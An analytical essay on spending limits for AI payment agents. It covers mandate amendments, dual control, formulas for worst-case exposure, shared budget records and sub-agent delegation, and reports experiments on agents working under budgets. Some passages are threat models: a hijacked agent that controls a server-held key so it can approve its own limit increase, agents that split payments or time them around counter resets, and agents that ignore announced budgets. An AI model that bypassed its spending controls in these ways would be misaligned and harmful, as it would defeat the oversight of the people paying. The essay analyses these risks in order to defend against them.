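On Dakota's platform, a customer can ask a payment agent to pay someone 10 USDC every month until December. The agent drafts the plan, and the platform sends each payment on its date if an active mandate covers it. Each mandate authorises one key, usually the agent's, to spend.

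Dakota's *Amend a mandate* describes how to change such a mandate. The feature is in beta and works in four steps.

1. The customer's software reads the current mandate and its version number, say 1.
2. The software writes out the complete new rule, including the parts that stay the same.
3. Someone with a recognised key, other than the one the mandate authorises to spend, signs the new rule together with the word "amend" and the new version number, 2.
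4. Dakota checks the signature and adds version 2, which applies at once. Version 1 stays on record unchanged.

The version number stops anyone from reusing an old signature. If the customer raises a limit in version 2 and lowers it in version 3, nobody can resubmit the signature for version 2 to restore the higher limit.

Past spending carries over to the new version of the mandate. An agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit has 11,000 left after an increase to 20,000. Previously, the customer had to cancel the mandate and create another, which took two rounds of signing and reset the agent's recorded spending to zero. The agent in this example could then have spent 29,000 in the month.

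Dakota rejects any amendment to the currency, the blockchain or the budget period. The period can't change because Dakota's spending records don't show which kind of period applied, so a switch from monthly to weekly would regroup all past payments.

Dakota's most careful rule is to refuse a new payee unless the revised mandate also has a ceiling across all payees. Suppose the household's mandate has no overall budget and allows $500 a month at each of three shops, so the agent can spend $1,500 a month. Adding a fourth shop with the same limit raises this to $2,000, although nobody has edited an amount. With an overall ceiling of $1,500, adding the shop doesn't increase what the agent can spend.

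Swapping one shop for another counts as adding, because the new shop starts with an unused $500. Without the ceiling, the agent could spend $1,500 at the first three shops and another $500 at the replacement, even though the list never has more than three names. Removing a shop needs no ceiling. Dakota's *Mandate signing* says that a safeguard against increasing an agent's authority must never prevent the user from reducing it.

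The ceiling forces the customer to state a total, which is useful because few people multiply the number of payees by the limit for each. But the customer can choose any total, including $15,000. Dakota also accepts a maximum number of payments as the ceiling. A limit of twelve payments a month would satisfy the rule for the fourth shop, but four payments of $500 would still come to $2,000. Dakota already requires the ceiling to be an amount when a customer changes the kind of payee, say from named recipients to blockchain addresses, and keeps an amount limit for each payee. The same requirement would fix the rule for added payees.

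The household could avoid the payee rule by signing a second mandate. Dakota's *Direct Control* explains that the platform compares each payment with the customer's active mandates when the payment is due. Since Dakota counts spending separately for each mandate, the household could leave its three-shop mandate unchanged and sign another that allows $500 at the fourth shop. It would again be exposed to $2,000 a month. Somebody would still have to sign the new mandate, but that person would see only the $500.

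Dakota has also changed the rules for all its customers. In July 2026, Dakota's *Agentic Payments* described mandates as immutable and instructed customers to create an additional mandate to extend an agent's authority. Dakota now allows amendments, so increasing a limit no longer resets the budget and is easier to do. The change seems worthwhile for most customers, but those who wanted a limit that nobody could edit no longer have one. The documentation doesn't yet fully reflect the change. Its main text allows amendments to the kind of payee, but its description of the request format forbids them.

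### What a second signature proves

Under Dakota's signing rule, which it calls dual control, the agent's key can't approve, amend or cancel the agent's own mandate, even to reduce it. This protects the customer from a hijacked agent that tries to raise its own limit. However, one person with one recognised key can approve any increase, and often no other human has been involved before that person signs.

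Approving an increase may not require a person. Dakota accepts signatures from passkeys, hardware devices and keys stored on a server. For a passkey, it checks that someone was present, but not that they entered a PIN or used a fingerprint. A key on a server can sign with nobody there. If the agent can control the server that holds a company's approving key, it can in practice approve its own increase, and the records will still show two separate signers.

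Rain's rule that only a human administrator may change the terms of transfers excludes that arrangement, if Rain can tell an administrator from software using the administrator's login. The Paypers' account of the launch mentions neither a second administrator nor a waiting period. An administrator who doubled every limit to clear a queue of refused payments would comply with the rule.

### Replacing a mandate and approving an exception

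Nobody can edit a signed AP2 mandate without invalidating its signature, so a household that wants to raise the cap has to approve a new mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires users to authenticate again during the session, for instance with a fingerprint, when they set conditions for purchases in their absence. Loosening a limit therefore requires the same authentication as setting it.

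The old mandate remains usable, though. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent stores its mandates and selects one to present for each purchase. If the household signs a second $1,000 mandate in the middle of the month, the agent has both budgets. If the household signs a $500 mandate instead, the agent can still use the $1,000 one. AP2's authorisation model describes no step for cancelling the earlier mandate, so a stricter replacement may have no effect until the earlier one expires. This hardly matters with the one-hour lifetime in AP2's examples, but it would matter with a six-month lifetime.

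The agent also drafts the replacement limit. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker, so an approval screen should show the old limit beside the new one. People are more likely to notice a jump from $100 to $1,000 than a $1,000 cap shown alone.

*Provable Authority* describes a system that keeps old permissions on record but checks at each payment whether they still apply. Every amendment creates a new linked entry, so an auditor can see what the agent was allowed to spend on any past date. A reduced limit takes effect even if the agent still has a copy of the old record. For low-risk payments, the reduction may apply after a short delay, because the system can accept a recently saved status instead of checking the current one.

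Approving an exception, such as the fictional firm's $50,000 payment, leaves the agent's standing limits unchanged. The manager needs her own authority for a payment of that size. Her approval covers only one combination of payee, account and amount, so if the vendor's account number changes afterwards, she has to approve the payment again.

This arrangement suits the household's occasional $140 order but works less well when large orders become routine, because the household has to approve each one. A product could undermine it by putting an "always allow" button next to the one for approving a single order. Either would take one tap, but "always allow" would also apply to every later order. ChainIT, the company behind the proposal, describes an architecture rather than a trial, so it is unknown how often people would choose the permanent option.

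### Who gains from a higher limit

A tight limit inconveniences a household right away, when an order fails or someone has to stop and approve it, while any harm from a loose limit is uncertain and comes later. A parent whose grocery order is refused when the fridge is empty therefore has a strong reason to raise the cap and little reason to lower it the following week.

A company that takes a share of spending has a reason to encourage customers to raise their limits. If it earns 1% of what its customers' agents spend, an extra $500 a month from one household brings in $5. If the company had to refund every wrong purchase in full, it would lose money on that extra spending once refunds exceeded $5. If the household or the shop bears those losses, the company gains from the higher limit however careless the agent is. American Express's promise to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents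 therefore gives it a reason for caution that a company without such a promise lacks.

Card networks have an interest in the number of payments as well as their total value. Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, said he had never seen a bigger growth opportunity than agents, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Payments in Full's *Is Agentic Commerce good for Visa?* quotes another Visa executive, Suh, who expects agents to split purchases and calls transactions "a very important unit of measure in our business". Visa's *Agentic Commerce* lists very small payments between machines as another new use for its technology.

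Splitting an order into smaller payments would weaken a cap on each payment without anyone raising it. An agent could divide the $140 order into two payments of $70, both within the $100 cap, and Visa would process two transactions instead of one. A network could therefore be content with low caps on single payments, as long as the limits on their number and total were generous. Payments in Full doubts Suh's forecast and considers splitting either unlikely or less of a benefit to Visa than predicted. The household's $1,000 monthly budget would cap the total whether or not the agent split its orders.

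### Features that could slow widening

An expiry date is most useful when people might forget to reverse a change. If the household raises its budget for Christmas and the increase ends on 31 December, no one has to remember to lower the budget in January. Dakota's amendments can't set up a temporary increase like this, because they can't change a mandate's dates and many mandates have no end date. An increase made by amendment therefore lasts until someone reverses it. The household would do better to sign a second mandate that expires on 31 December, with a small budget because it adds to the first mandate's budget.

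Expiry does much less to stop a household from raising its limit, because the household can ask for a higher one at each renewal. The company can make this more likely by pre-filling the renewal form with the previous month's highest spending. If the form showed the old limit instead, the household would at least have to type in the larger number itself.

Another option is to let people tighten a limit at once but make them wait to loosen it. With a 48-hour wait, the parent facing the empty fridge can't use a higher cap for tonight's order. They would have to approve that order individually, and might no longer want the increase two days later. The wait would also give the household time to cancel an increase requested by someone who had stolen a key, though it would not stop a person who was willing to wait.

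None of the four designs in the table describes such a delay. Dakota applies increases and reductions equally quickly, and both need a signature from someone other than the agent's signer. A company that loses sales during the wait would be tempted to shorten it or offer an urgent increase. The wait would also have to apply to new permissions, or the household could avoid it by signing a second mandate.

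Lowering a limit partway through the month can stop all payments. If the agent has spent $700 of its $1,000 budget and the household lowers the limit to $600, the agent can't pay for anything until the next month. Dakota warns developers that "reduce my limit" and "stop all payments this month" feel like different actions to a user. A household surprised by a refused pharmacy order might raise the limit again and be reluctant to lower it in future. Developers could avoid this by offering to start the lower limit next month, alongside an immediate stop for emergencies. Dakota lets a customer revoke an agent, after which its scheduled payments fail.

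A second human approver is a better check on one impatient person, especially in a company where the approver gains nothing from the purchase. The check is weaker in a household where both parents dislike approving orders. The provider can't supply a missing approval unless it holds one of the keys, but it can make the second approver optional and off by default for new customers.

A ceiling set by someone else is the hardest of these features for the principal to get around. A bank might limit the household's card to $2,000 a month, whatever the agent's app allows. *Provable Authority* builds in such a ceiling by combining the limits on the person, the organisation and the agent, so that the strictest one applies. For example, a manager who can authorise only $25,000 can't give her agent a $40,000 limit.

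The protection a ceiling gives depends on the incentives of whoever sets it. A bank that pays for some of the mistakes has a reason to keep the ceiling low, while a company that earns more as spending rises could raise it for all its customers at once. The protection also depends on whose spending the ceiling counts. Rain lets its business clients limit the combined spending of all their users, which protects the business from a very large total. If that limit were $500,000, one household's spending could still rise from $1,000 to $5,000 a month without reaching it.

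### The case for raising limits

The household set its first limits before it had seen the agent buy anything. If the agent then handles months of orders without a mistake and the limits stay the same, someone has to keep approving orders even though the risk now looks smaller. A limit that can never rise may also lead people to give the agent unrestricted access, for example by sharing a card number.

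Visa expects limits to loosen in this way. In a January 2026 post reported in TrendFlows' *When Your AI Agent Picks Up the Tab*, Pavan HS, a senior director of product at Visa, predicted that trust would start with small transactions and move to larger ones over several years. In September 2026, Visa wrote that consumers would need purchases with a human involved to work reliably before they moved to fully autonomous ones. The advice is sensible, though Visa also gains as these payments grow.

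A good record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. The household's agent makes 36 orders in three months. If each order has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the probability that all 36 are right is (1 − *p*)³⁶, which is 5% when *p* is about 8%. So three months without an error can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the agent gets about one order a month wrong. After a year of 144 orders without an error, the highest error rate that can't be ruled out is about 2%.

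The calculation also assumes that future orders resemble past ones. Seventy-dollar baskets from three familiar shops are weak evidence of how the agent would handle a $600 laptop from a new seller, and a dishonest seller has more to gain from the larger order. If the agent's company replaces the underlying model, part of the record comes from a model that no longer does the shopping. Visa, which argues for a "slow and steady" approach, notes that people still review and approve what the agent does in most current purchases. Those purchases show how well the agent and a person do together, which may be better than the agent does alone.

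*Provable Authority* includes the principle "no implicit trust from prior success", under which an earlier approval doesn't count beyond its original scope. Limits can still be raised after a good record, but someone with authority has to decide on the increase. A bad record should also be able to lower them. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe* quotes Visa's Rubail Birwadker, who wants "some form of continuous validation of agent behavior". A product that suggests a higher cap after 36 good orders should also suggest a lower one after two bad ones.

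The household can also choose which limit to raise. If approving its $140 orders is the main nuisance, it can raise the cap on each payment from $100 to $150 and keep the $1,000 monthly budget and the list of three shops. The $140 orders would then go through without approval. A single mistake could cost $50 more, but the most the agent could misspend in a month would still be $1,000. Adding $500 to the monthly budget instead would raise that maximum by half, and the $140 orders would still need approval.

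## Formal analysis: the most an agent can misspend within its limits

Raising the household's payment cap from $100 to $150 leaves the most it can lose in a month at $1,000, because the monthly budget is the tighter limit. A short formula covers the general case. Let *c* be the cap on one payment, *n* the number of payments the agent may make in each period, *T* the number of periods, *B* the budget for the whole time, and *F* the funds the agent can reach. The agent's exposure is then

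exposure = min(*B*, *c* × *n* × *T*, *F*).

A missing limit counts as infinite. The table applies the formula to a 30-day month and an account holding $20,000.

| Limits in force | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a payment | Only the funds stop the agent | $20,000 |
| $100 a payment, five payments a day | $100 × 5 × 30 | $15,000 |
| The same, with a $1,000 total budget | The smallest of $1,000, $15,000 and $20,000 | $1,000 |

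A limit of five payments a day permits 150 payments in a month when the household needs only twelve. Once the household adds a budget, the daily limit no longer affects the total the agent can spend. It still slows the loss, since the agent needs ten payments of $100 to use up $1,000 and can make only five on the first day. If the household reads its alerts that evening and stops the agent, it loses $500 instead of $1,000. A velocity limit therefore mainly helps people who check their account between payments.

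### What a reset lets through

If the counter resets at midnight, a hijacked agent can make five payments at 11:58 p.m. and five more at 12:01 a.m. Each payment is within the daily limit, but together they spend the month's $1,000 in three minutes.

Any limit of *n* payments per calendar period allows 2*n* payments in a short interval around the reset. Over a longer interval, the excess is still at most one period's allowance. A 30-day interval that starts at noon touches 31 calendar days, so without a budget the agent could make 155 payments and spend $15,500. The formula remains correct if *T* counts every calendar day that the interval touches.

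A rolling limit counts the payments made in the preceding 24 hours. At 12:01 a.m. the five payments from 11:58 p.m. still count, so the agent has to wait almost a day before paying again. Only a minimum gap between payments would prevent it from making all five within a minute.

AESP, Wang's protocol for checking payments before signing them, combines rolling 24-hour and seven-day limits with a calendar-month limit. A rolling limit of $300 in any seven days would stop the household's agent from spending $1,000 on 31 January and another $1,000 on 1 February. Wang also warns that if an agent may pay only during certain hours, an attacker can queue payments for the moment those hours begin and spend the day's remaining budget within seconds.

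### Why a total budget needs a shared record

A company can check a $100 cap or an allowlist by looking at a single payment, and an expiry date by also checking a clock. To enforce a budget, it also needs to know about earlier payments. Suppose a company keeps no record of them and receives a request for $100 from an agent with a $1,000 budget. The request looks the same whether the agent has spent nothing or $950. The company has to give the same answer in both cases, so it either refuses a payment that the household allowed or lets the total reach $1,050.

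The agent could carry the record itself, as a remaining balance signed by the last company to approve a payment. But a hijacked agent would present an old balance that showed more money left. The signature would be genuine, so only a company that had a record of the newer balance would notice that the old one was out of date.

Now suppose two companies check payments against the same $1,000 budget, but each accurately records only the payments it handles. Each can approve up to $1,000, so the agent can spend $2,000. With *k* separate records, the budget term in the formula becomes *k* × *B*. If the companies also count daily payments separately, the limit of five payments a day becomes 5*k*.

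*Cross-Merchant Budget Enforcement*, a sample program proposed for AP2's GitHub repository, shows how an agent with a $100 budget can spend $120. The agent spends $60 at each of two merchants, and each merchant's software approves the payment because it starts from a total of zero. The sample responds to issue 207 in the same repository, which describes this problem.

The sample's solution is an outside budget authority that both merchants consult before accepting payment. When the first merchant requests $60, the authority checks the balance and holds the money in one step, so two requests can't both pass against the same balance. The second merchant also requests $60, but only $40 remains, so the authority refuses. The sample simulates the authority inside a single program, so it doesn't test what happens when a message between companies is lost.

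The merchants could instead sign a running list of purchases attached to the mandate, but the pet-food seller would then learn what the household spends at the pharmacy. The household could also give each merchant a fixed share of the budget. The merchants would then not need to communicate, but a large order at one shop may fail even though part of another shop's share is unspent.

### Whether AP2 version 0.2 settles the matter

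The credential provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor all verify payment mandates. AP2 version 0.2 defines the total but doesn't specify which of them keeps the record or how they could share one.

Whether this matters depends on the route payments take. Each payment has to satisfy every company on its route, so one company with a complete record is enough to enforce the limit. If the household lists a single debit card and one credential provider handles all its payments, that provider can hold the total to $1,000 even if each shop's processor counts only its own sales. With two cards, two credential providers and no shared record elsewhere, the agent can spend $2,000. The household can reduce this risk by allowing only one card, if the company behind that card keeps count.

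Some companies don't yet enforce budgets across payments. FARIGATE, a commercial gateway that verifies AP2 mandates, records budget and recurrence conditions as evidence, but its documentation lists enforcement across payments as future work. If a household's payments passed only through such a gateway, its signed $1,000 budget would not stop an agent from spending more than $1,000 in total.

The deterministic code that guards the agent's signing key could also keep the record. Every purchase under the mandate needs a signature from that key, so the record would cover all cards and shops. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* allows the agent's company to have a technology provider run the code. Keeping the record there would make the household rely on the agent's side to enforce the agent's budget, which is acceptable only if the model can't reach the code.

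Ecommerce Guide's *Agentic commerce protocols* reports that the 1 September 2026 draft framework from EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, includes shared "Intent Services" for permissions that last over time, including cumulative budgets. These would give the card networks a common place to keep the running total, though the draft doesn't commit any bank to using them.

A budget limits spending to the signed amount only where one record covers every payment. AP2's security guidance therefore claims more than this arrangement can deliver when it states that enforcing the conditions keeps the worst-case financial impact "strictly bounded" even if the model chooses badly.

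### Reserving money before a payment starts

Even a single record can be inaccurate while a payment is under way. Suppose the agent has spent $900 of its $1,000 limit and requests a $100 payment, but no reply arrives. If the software assumes the payment failed and restores the $100, the agent can spend it elsewhere. The first payment may still go through, bringing the total to $1,100.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for a travel business whose agents book flights and hotels. A trusted payment service stands between the agents and the payment provider and follows three rules.

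1. The service records each payment in a permanent journal before giving it authority to proceed.
2. To close a task, the service raises a "fence". After that it neither records nor authorises new payments, though earlier ones may still complete.
3. The service treats the task as closed only when every payment in the journal has either completed or become permanently impossible, and it has a truthful outcome for each.

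The proof relies on the journal containing every payment that has happened or could still happen. This holds because each payment is recorded before it is authorised, completing a payment uses up an existing authorisation, and cancelling an authorisation adds nothing. Once the fence stops the journal from growing, nobody can introduce a payment that the service has missed. Nandi and colleagues verified the argument with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and found that removing any one of eight premises made the proof fail.

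The software applies the same order to money, so a coordinator claims a task's spending allowance before any work begins. If a trip has a budget of $500 and one task claims $300, only $200 remains for everything else. Retiring the $300 allowance stops further use but doesn't free the money, because a payment may still be on its way. The coordinator can safely release an allowance that nobody has claimed. The Lean proof doesn't cover these monetary rules, because it tracks each payment's identity but not its amount.

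The business can stay within a limit without knowing whether the hotel payment went through, as long as it reserves enough money to cover every payment that might. It does need to know the outcome to get unused money back, and the software can't yet reclaim money automatically after a task has claimed it. If the provider never reports a result, the $300 stays reserved, and later bookings may be refused even if the hotel payment never went through.

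Nandi and colleagues tested the journal and the fence in 864 sequences of events, including lost replies and restarts. The service resolved 768 and correctly kept the other 96 open because a payment could still occur. An early version failed in a different test, with several programs running at once. One program read a payment's status, paused, and then applied that outdated status after another program had recorded the final one. The service detected a contradiction and could not close the task. Nandi and colleagues fixed the fault, which arose in the software even though the model had been verified. All these tests used a simulated provider, so they don't show how a real one would behave.

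AESP treats reservations in much the same way. It deducts the amount when it approves a payment and restores it only if signing fails. Once the signed payment has left the protected software, AESP never restores the amount, because the agent could still send the payment to the blockchain.

Scheduled payments need similar care. According to Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget*, the remaining balance already accounts for payments that are scheduled but not yet due. A developer who ignores that balance can schedule too many payments. Dakota will then refuse one on its due date, which keeps spending within the limit but leaves somebody unpaid with no earlier warning.

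### When a count protects better than an amount

The exposure formula assumes that all the money within the limits could be misspent. A more specific rule can sometimes bring the worst case below the budget. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) shows this with a finance agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units.

Before leaving the agent alone, the company approves an original recipient and one replacement for each payment, since a supplier might, for example, have changed its bank account. It allows at most one replacement in the batch. The agent holds valid permissions for all eight combinations of payment and recipient. The company later decides to replace the recipient of the 12-unit payment. If an attacker controls the agent and the payments fall due before the payment software can verify this decision, the attacker can mix recipients from different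 plans.

One defence is a cap on the total paid to replacement recipients. The cap has to be at least 12, or the company's real plan would fail. The other defence is a limit of one payment, of any size, to a replacement.

| Limit on replacements | Worst set of wrong payments | Units at risk |
|---|---|---|
| At most 12 units | 12 to the outdated recipient, and 4 to each of three replacements the company did not choose | 24 |
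| At most one payment | 12 to the outdated recipient, and 4 to one replacement the company did not choose | 16 |

No rule can lower the 16 without blocking a plan that the payer approved. Suppose the company had instead replaced the recipient of the second payment. The correct batch would then send 12 units to the first original recipient, 4 to the second recipient's replacement, and 4 to each of the other two originals, and the payment software would have to let it through. In the real case, the company replaced the first recipient, but the attacker can submit the same batch. The software receives the same requests with the same balances and deadlines, so it has to let the batch through again. This time the 12 units and the replacement's 4 go to the wrong recipients, a total of 16.

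The count limit reaches this minimum in general. If the payer allows *q* replacements and amounts don't change with the recipient, an attacker can send at most *q* payments to outdated recipients and *q* to wrongly chosen replacements. The amount at risk is therefore the sum of the 2*q* largest payments, or of all payments if there are fewer than 2*q*.

The proof holds only while the software has no trustworthy way to tell which plan is current. If every payment can wait until the software verifies the company's decision, the amount at risk falls to zero. The proof also assumes that the payer is honest, the accounting is accurate, and no fresh approval is given during the dangerous interval.

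Zheng and colleagues prove that, with *n* payments and *q* allowed changes, a count limit can reduce the worst-case loss by at most a fraction (*n* − 2*q*) / (2(*n* − *q*)) compared with the tightest single amount cap. For four payments and one change, this maximum is one third, which the four-payment example reaches with its drop from 24 to 16. When all payments are equal, or at least half of them may change, the two limits allow the same worst-case loss.

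Gains on more varied amounts were smaller. The paper grouped into batches 356,613 amounts from IBM's AMLSim, a set of simulated bank transactions, and 1,980 amounts from its own payment scenarios. The recipients and permitted changes were invented for both.

| Amounts | Payments in a batch | Changes allowed | Reduction in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | 16 to 64 | A quarter of the payments | 16.23–16.88% |
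| AMLSim | 32 | One | 2.62% |
| AMLSim | 64 | One | 1.32% |
| The authors' scenarios, regrouped | 16 to 64 | A quarter of the payments | 10.12–12.52% |
| The authors' scenarios, in original sequences | 2 to 8 | One | 2.69% |

In the original sequences, the count limit improved 286 of 760 cases and tied in the other 474. The larger reductions depend on big batches with many permitted changes, which were added after earlier results showed only small gains. The paper describes the study as exploratory and reports every combination tried. One batch of eight payments was also run through MetaMask's delegation software on a local test network. Both limits let all 37 approved plans complete, and the count limit reduced the worst loss by 13.74%.

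Three of the four authors work at FluxA, a payments firm with an interest in controls for agents that make payments. The paper still acknowledges that an ordinary count limit, set correctly, protects just as well as ActWithin, so it doesn't read much like an advertisement. A company that lets its agent make exceptions can use the result without buying anything, by limiting the number of exceptions as well as their total value. The benefit is likely to be modest if the company allows only one exception in a large batch.

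### Passing limits on to other agents

An agent may hand parts of its task to other agents. Suppose a company's AI travel agent has $1,000 and gives the flight, hotel and car-rental bookings to three sub-agents. To keep them within the parent's limits, each sub-agent's permissions must be a subset of the parent's, and its spending must also count against the parent's budget. The subset rule alone would allow each sub-agent a $1,000 limit, so together they could spend $3,000, as they could with three separate cards.

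AESP applies both rules. Each sub-agent's permitted actions must be a subset of its parent's, its limits come out of the parent's remaining budget, and its spending also counts toward the parent's. If the travel agent has already spent $200, it can reserve $300 for flights and $400 for a hotel, leaving $100 for itself. The whole group can't spend more than $1,000. The software has to convert a reservation into spending when a payment goes through, because counting both would make a $300 flight use up $600 of the budget.

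The human owner must sign the certificate and policy for each AESP sub-agent, and a parent agent can't approve its sub-agents' requests. This stops a hijacked agent from creating sub-agents to help it misspend, but a task that needed ten short-lived helpers would require ten signatures before any of them could buy anything.

AESP's budgets apply separately to each token on each blockchain, with no combined ceiling. If a company sets a $1,000 limit for each of two stablecoins, its agent can misspend up to $2,000, even without sub-agents.

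*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves a related result for permissions of all kinds, including access to files and email. At each handover, software outside the model keeps only the permissions that both the parent and the sub-agent's role allow. It also combines their lists of forbidden action pairs, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. A sub-agent therefore never gains permissions at a handover, and Muruaga proves that the resources it could damage if hijacked are always a subset of those its parent could damage.

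The proof requires each sub-agent to inherit what its parent has already used. In terms of money, suppose the parent has used $700 of a $1,000 ceiling and creates a sub-agent with a ceiling of $900. The sub-agent's count starts at $700, so it can spend $200. If the count started at zero, the sub-agent could spend $900 even though its parent had only $300 left.

This result doesn't by itself give a company a spending limit. Muruaga's budget has six ceilings, among them the number of handovers, irreversible effects and computing cost, but none on total payments. The theorem also compares agents only along a single chain of delegation, so two sub-agents in the example could each have $200 left and together spend $400, more than the parent's remaining $300, unless they shared a running total. In tests on 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the checks lowered the agents' usefulness score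 by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

A shared total is hard to maintain when messages repeat or connections fail. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, address this with exclusive credits, which only one agent can hold at a time. When the travel agent gives the hotel agent $400 in credits, the travel agent can no longer spend them. If the connection between the two then breaks, only the hotel agent can spend that $400. The company avoids overspending, but it may have $400 sitting unused with one agent while another can't pay for a flight. Zhu and Wang prove that spending stays within the budget despite crashes, repeated messages and late payments, assuming that every payment passes through their gateways and that records survive failures.

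### What the proofs assume and cannot cover

All of these guarantees fail if the agent can pay by another route. Nandi and colleagues ran two simulations that differed by one payment not recorded by the service. The agent's side spent 200 cents in one run and 300 in the other, but the service's information about its known payments was identical in both, so inspecting its own journal could not have revealed the difference. A forgotten shop login with a stored card has the same effect for a household. The household's true exposure is the total the agent can spend across every route available to it, including routes that no mandate mentions.

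The formula also covers only payments, but an agent may create other obligations. A $50 deposit on a $600 non-refundable holiday is within a $100 cap, but the household may owe another $550. ActWithin measures the amount sent to wrong recipients before refunds, fees and recoveries, so its figures don't estimate the final loss either.

Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls the agent and don't estimate how often that happens. Readers can use their results to tell which of two limits leaves less money at risk, but not whether either risk is worth taking.

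The most important question these analyses leave out is whether anyone wanted the purchase. Muruaga explicitly excludes poor choices an agent makes within its authority, and Nandi and colleagues exclude whether a booking succeeds. ActWithin can classify a payment as wrong only because it takes the company's true plan as given. Zheng and colleagues leave open how software would work out the approved plans from a plain-language instruction.

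The argument behind the 16 units also applies here. Suppose the agent orders $40 of coffee from the supermarket once when the cupboard is empty and again when it is full. If the shop, the bank and the wallet receive the same information both times, any rule that allows the first order must also allow the second. Telling the orders apart requires information from the household, such as a person's confirmation of the order or an up-to-date cupboard inventory that the agent can't alter.

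## Experiments and incident records: how agents behave under a cap

A worst-case calculation assumes that an agent spends every dollar as badly as its limits allow, but most agents presumably do better. Experiments can show how agents usually behave with a budget, and incident records show what has happened to people whose software had no effective budget.

### Announcing a budget and enforcing it

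The most careful test involved repairing programs instead of buying anything. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* gave a language model short Python programs that each contained a bug. The model submitted corrected versions and received only the number of hidden tests each one passed. Its budget was in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that providers charge for.

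In the main comparison, researchers ran each of 136 programs four times in each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and software blocked any call likely to exceed it. In one condition, the researchers replaced the budget announcement with a neutral sentence of similar length, saying that the task belonged to a batch of evaluations. They included this placebo because any extra sentence in a model's instructions can change its results.

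| Condition | Programs fixed | Tokens per run | Tokens per program fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget announced but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap enforced, no sentence | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap enforced, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap enforced and announced | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap without telling the model lowered the share of programs fixed by 20.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0). It also cut the tokens used per program fixed by a factor of nearly twelve. Without a cap, a quarter of the runs continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs used most of the tokens.

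Announcing the enforced cap did not help. The share of programs the model fixed was 2.8 points lower with the announcement than with a neutral sentence, with an interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Compared with adding no sentence, the announcement raised the share by 4.4 points and the neutral sentence raised it by 7.2, so without the neutral sentence as a placebo, the researchers could easily have concluded that the announcement helped. A running countdown of the remaining budget did no better than a neutral line in its place, and under a tighter cap the announcement seemed to do slight harm.

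An unenforced budget is the closest equivalent to a limit typed into a chat. In that condition, 121 of the 544 runs reached the hidden ceiling, about 26 times the budget in the model's instructions, compared with 136 when there was no budget. The model had no running count of its tokens, which may explain the overruns, but a household that relied on such an instruction would still have to pay the bill.

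The results come from one fairly small open model on short programs. A second, weaker model fixed 11.1% of programs without a cap and none with one. The researchers had planned to run their main test on a leading commercial model but lacked the money. They set their analysis plan before collecting the main data and logged later changes, but did not register the plan publicly. They tried only one neutral sentence, so its mention of an evaluation may have caused part of the improvement.

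### How far a computing budget resembles a shopping budget

In both cases, outside software refuses further spending, which can leave a task unfinished. But the researchers deliberately set a cap that many runs would hit, while the household's $100 cap is well above its usual $70 order and should interrupt far fewer tasks. The experiment also suggests that a looser cap lets an agent finish more tasks. On a separate set of 18 programs, the model fixed 63.0% with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four.

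A shopping agent can also make better use of knowing its cap than a coding agent can. If it knows the cap is $100 and the basket costs $112, it can remove the coffee or choose a cheaper detergent. A coding agent can't tell in advance how many tokens a repair will take. The researchers suggest that announcing a limit might help when an agent can count exactly what it has left. The household should therefore still tell its agent about the cap, but let the bank enforce it.

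### Baskets that had to fit a budget

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested how well shopping agents keep to a budget in *ComboShoppingBench*. They gave 11 models 291 simulated tasks, such as equipping a new phone or ordering a meal for a group, and ran each model with and without extended reasoning. Every request stated a budget, but software checked the final price, after coupons and delivery, only once the agent had finished, so nothing prevented overspending.

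Between 53.6% and 87.3% of baskets met the budget, depending on the model and its settings. Some baskets failed because they cost too little, since a request could ask for "around" a certain sum or for a price range. Extended reasoning raised budget compliance for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 61.9% to 86.3%, but lowered it for Qwen3.6-27B from 74.6% to 63.2%. With extended reasoning, Qwen used its calculator less, averaging 1.19 calls instead of 4.21, and made more arithmetic errors.

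A bank that checked the total would have refused every basket above a maximum, even if the agent had added up the prices wrongly, but it could not have improved what was in the baskets. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning had the best overall result, yet 16.2% of its baskets missed something the user had asked for. Across all the models, the hardest requirements were about how items worked together, such as whether an accessory fitted a device.

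GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 61.2% of tasks. This is a hard shopping test, since an agent also had to find the best combination of coupons and report every price correctly. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, because Li and colleagues used it to create the tasks.

Agents can also use up a budget before buying everything the user asked for. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes an agent that had $1,000 to buy seven kinds of furniture and household goods, including a bed frame and a mattress. It chose items one at a time until the total passed $1,000, then stopped with some categories empty, although cheaper choices would have covered all seven. A hard cap would have blocked the last item but still left the user with an incomplete set. This is a single case from a paper arguing for a different way of building agents, so it is weak evidence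 of how often the problem occurs. Software could prevent it by checking the whole basket before the first payment, as AP2's item list allows for a single checkout.

### Bargaining with a known maximum

Knowing the budget can make an agent a worse negotiator. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over the prices of 50 products, which were electronics, vehicles and homes. Each buyer had instructions to get the lowest possible price and to reject any deal above its budget, which ranged from 80% of the wholesale price to 120% of the retail price.

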